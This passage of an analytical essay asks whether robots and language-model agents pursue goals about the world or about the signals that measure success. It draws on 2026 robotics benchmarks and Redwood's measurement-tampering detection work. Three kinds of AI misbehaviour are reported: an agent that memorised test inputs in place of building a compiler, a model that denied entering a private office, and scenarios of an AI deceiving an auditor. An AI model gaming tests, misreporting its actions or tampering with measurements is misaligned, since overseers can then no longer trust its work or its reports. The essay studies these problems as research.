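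Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as reward hacking because the hidden tests add no new requirements, but this seems too broad. Combining features is harder than building each one separately, so an honest but limited programmer would also have a gap. Such an agent might wrongly believe that its software works. One agent, however, produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs instead of translating programs. That is hard to see as an honest attempt at a compiler, and it fits a goal of passing the tests much better.

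### How robots get their goals

Many current robots receive their goals in ordinary language. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes and keeps the notes and code it writes. It then tries the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

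| Instruction | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| Put the laundry from the chair into the washing machine | Every piece is in the drum |
| Water all the potted plants | Each pot gets at least 60 ml, and no more than 20% spills |
| Add a number to the one on the abacus | The abacus shows the correct sum |

The conditions refer to the simulated world rather than the camera picture, so a robot would gain nothing by covering its camera. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, including every episode with the abacus. None of the models finished with any laundry in the machine, and together they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

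The laundry results mostly reflect a lack of skill, so they aren't evidence of what the robot was seeking. The successes with the abacus are more informative, because a model that can use it in ten different scenes isn't just reproducing one familiar picture. Dretske would count the model's many routes to the same result as a reason to say it represents the abacus. But Artificial Analysis didn't give the models a way to make the abacus only look right, so the test can't distinguish a goal about the abacus from a goal about its appearance.

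A picture can also specify a goal. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes an OpenAI employee who connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge in paint. Williams thought the painting was astonishingly good after five rounds. People care mostly about how a painting looks, so a picture specifies this goal fairly well. A picture would specify a grasp badly, as the 2017 arm shows. We can't tell from the painting whether Astra was seeking paint on the canvas or a matching camera image, because the arm produced both.

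Outside a simulation, no program has direct access to the true state of the world, so someone or something has to judge whether the robot succeeded. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another model tracked the workflow.

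The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts. The result shows that the system can reliably move real brackets, but not what the robot would do if it could make the workflow model record a bracket that the robot hadn't moved.

Robots increasingly use learned models to judge their own progress. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call knowing when a task is done one of the hardest challenges in robotics. Their model watches video and decides, for example, whether a robot has finished tightening a light bulb. When it sorted video frames into five stages of progress, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. It was 91.3% accurate at finding critical moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee.

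If such a robot leaves a bulb loose because its model judged the bulb to be tight, we would naturally say that the robot had a mistaken belief about the world. Hansen and Xu say that robots can use these judgements to retry failed steps, as we would expect of a machine seeking a tight bulb. But if engineers trained the robot to get a positive judgement from the model, it might learn to make a loose bulb look tight, as the 2017 arm learned to make an empty gripper look full.

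A camera at the side would have shown the gap between the 2017 arm and its object. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced an earlier model in the series that was better at interpreting scenes from several viewpoints. But people who evaluate robots still often rely on video. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), vision-language models score robots in simulated copies of real scenes, and paid volunteers compare pairs of videos. These judgements are evidence about how well a robot performs, not about its goal, and they can't account for anything the videos don't show.

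Current robots also make many ordinary mistakes. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that four leading models all did worse in a test when their camera images were noisy or partly blocked. In a separate experiment, a system with a record of its earlier actions put a block into a box in all four layouts. Without that record, it succeeded in only two. In the others, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. These robots seem to have lacked information about the world, and nothing suggests that they preferred a blocked camera.

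Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, compared how five Claude models behaved in written scenarios and when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rates don't predict how often this would happen in a home. The model seems to have brought the knife because it misread the scene, which is consistent with it having a goal about the world and a mistaken belief.

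Another of their results doesn't fit that description. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. The model misinformed a person without being mistaken itself, or at least without being confident that its denial was true. The denials don't show that it entered the office in order to produce a favourable report, so they aren't clear evidence of a goal about the signal either. They do show that asking a model what happened won't always reveal what it knows.

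### Finding out what a model knows

The Alignment Research Center posed this problem in 2021 with a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault, in which a program trained on people's answers may learn only to report what the cameras suggest. If researchers could read the information in a model's internal states directly, they could distinguish a robot that misclassified pyrite as gold from one that identified the pyrite correctly and still counted it as gold.

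Redwood Research turned the vault into a set of small computer programs. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, a program starts with a diamond in a list representing the vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then change the list or other parts of the program. Three measurements check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed description of the vault mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond, a hard rock passes the hardness check, and altered code makes the other two measurements come out as if the diamond were still there.

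The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to use its internal states to tell whether the diamond was still there. The training data included 5,000 simple programs whose measurements they could trust and 20,000 others that might contain tampering. All three measurements were positive in 50% of the second group, but the diamond was gone in one-fifth of those cases.

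One method uses cases of failed tampering, where the measurements disagree and something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a *probe*, to recognise these cases from the model's internal states, then tested whether it also detected tampering when all three measurements were positive. Another method first removes information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted programs using the remaining information.

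The researchers scored each method by how often it rated a random program with a real diamond above a random program with a successful fake. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Four methods beat simple alternatives on the diamond programs. The paper is inconsistent about how well they did. Its results section puts them well below a classifier trained on the true answers, but its summary table puts them close to it.

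Results on the other three datasets were weaker. One contains stories about an AI that must make a certain profit and may deceive an auditor who checks the company's bank account. The best method helped but was far from perfect. Another contains programs that pass their tests but may be wrong. For instance, a function that should add two numbers might double the first one, which would pass if the tests were 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. This dataset is the closest to the problem of checking code from a language model, but the more elaborate methods did worse on it than simple ones.

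The models in these experiments only predicted measurements. They had no goal of tampering, and the researchers constructed the discrepancies. The results therefore don't show a goal about the signal or the world. They do suggest that a model that predicts false measurements can contain usable information about the truth.

The general problem still appears to be open in 2026. The models in the 2023 study had at most 7 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading models have. Larger models may represent the truth more clearly or in a form that is harder to find. The probes also relied on patterns in tampering that people had written or prompted. A model that learned its own ways of tampering might leave different traces, and if its attempts rarely failed, there would be few inconsistent measurements to learn from.
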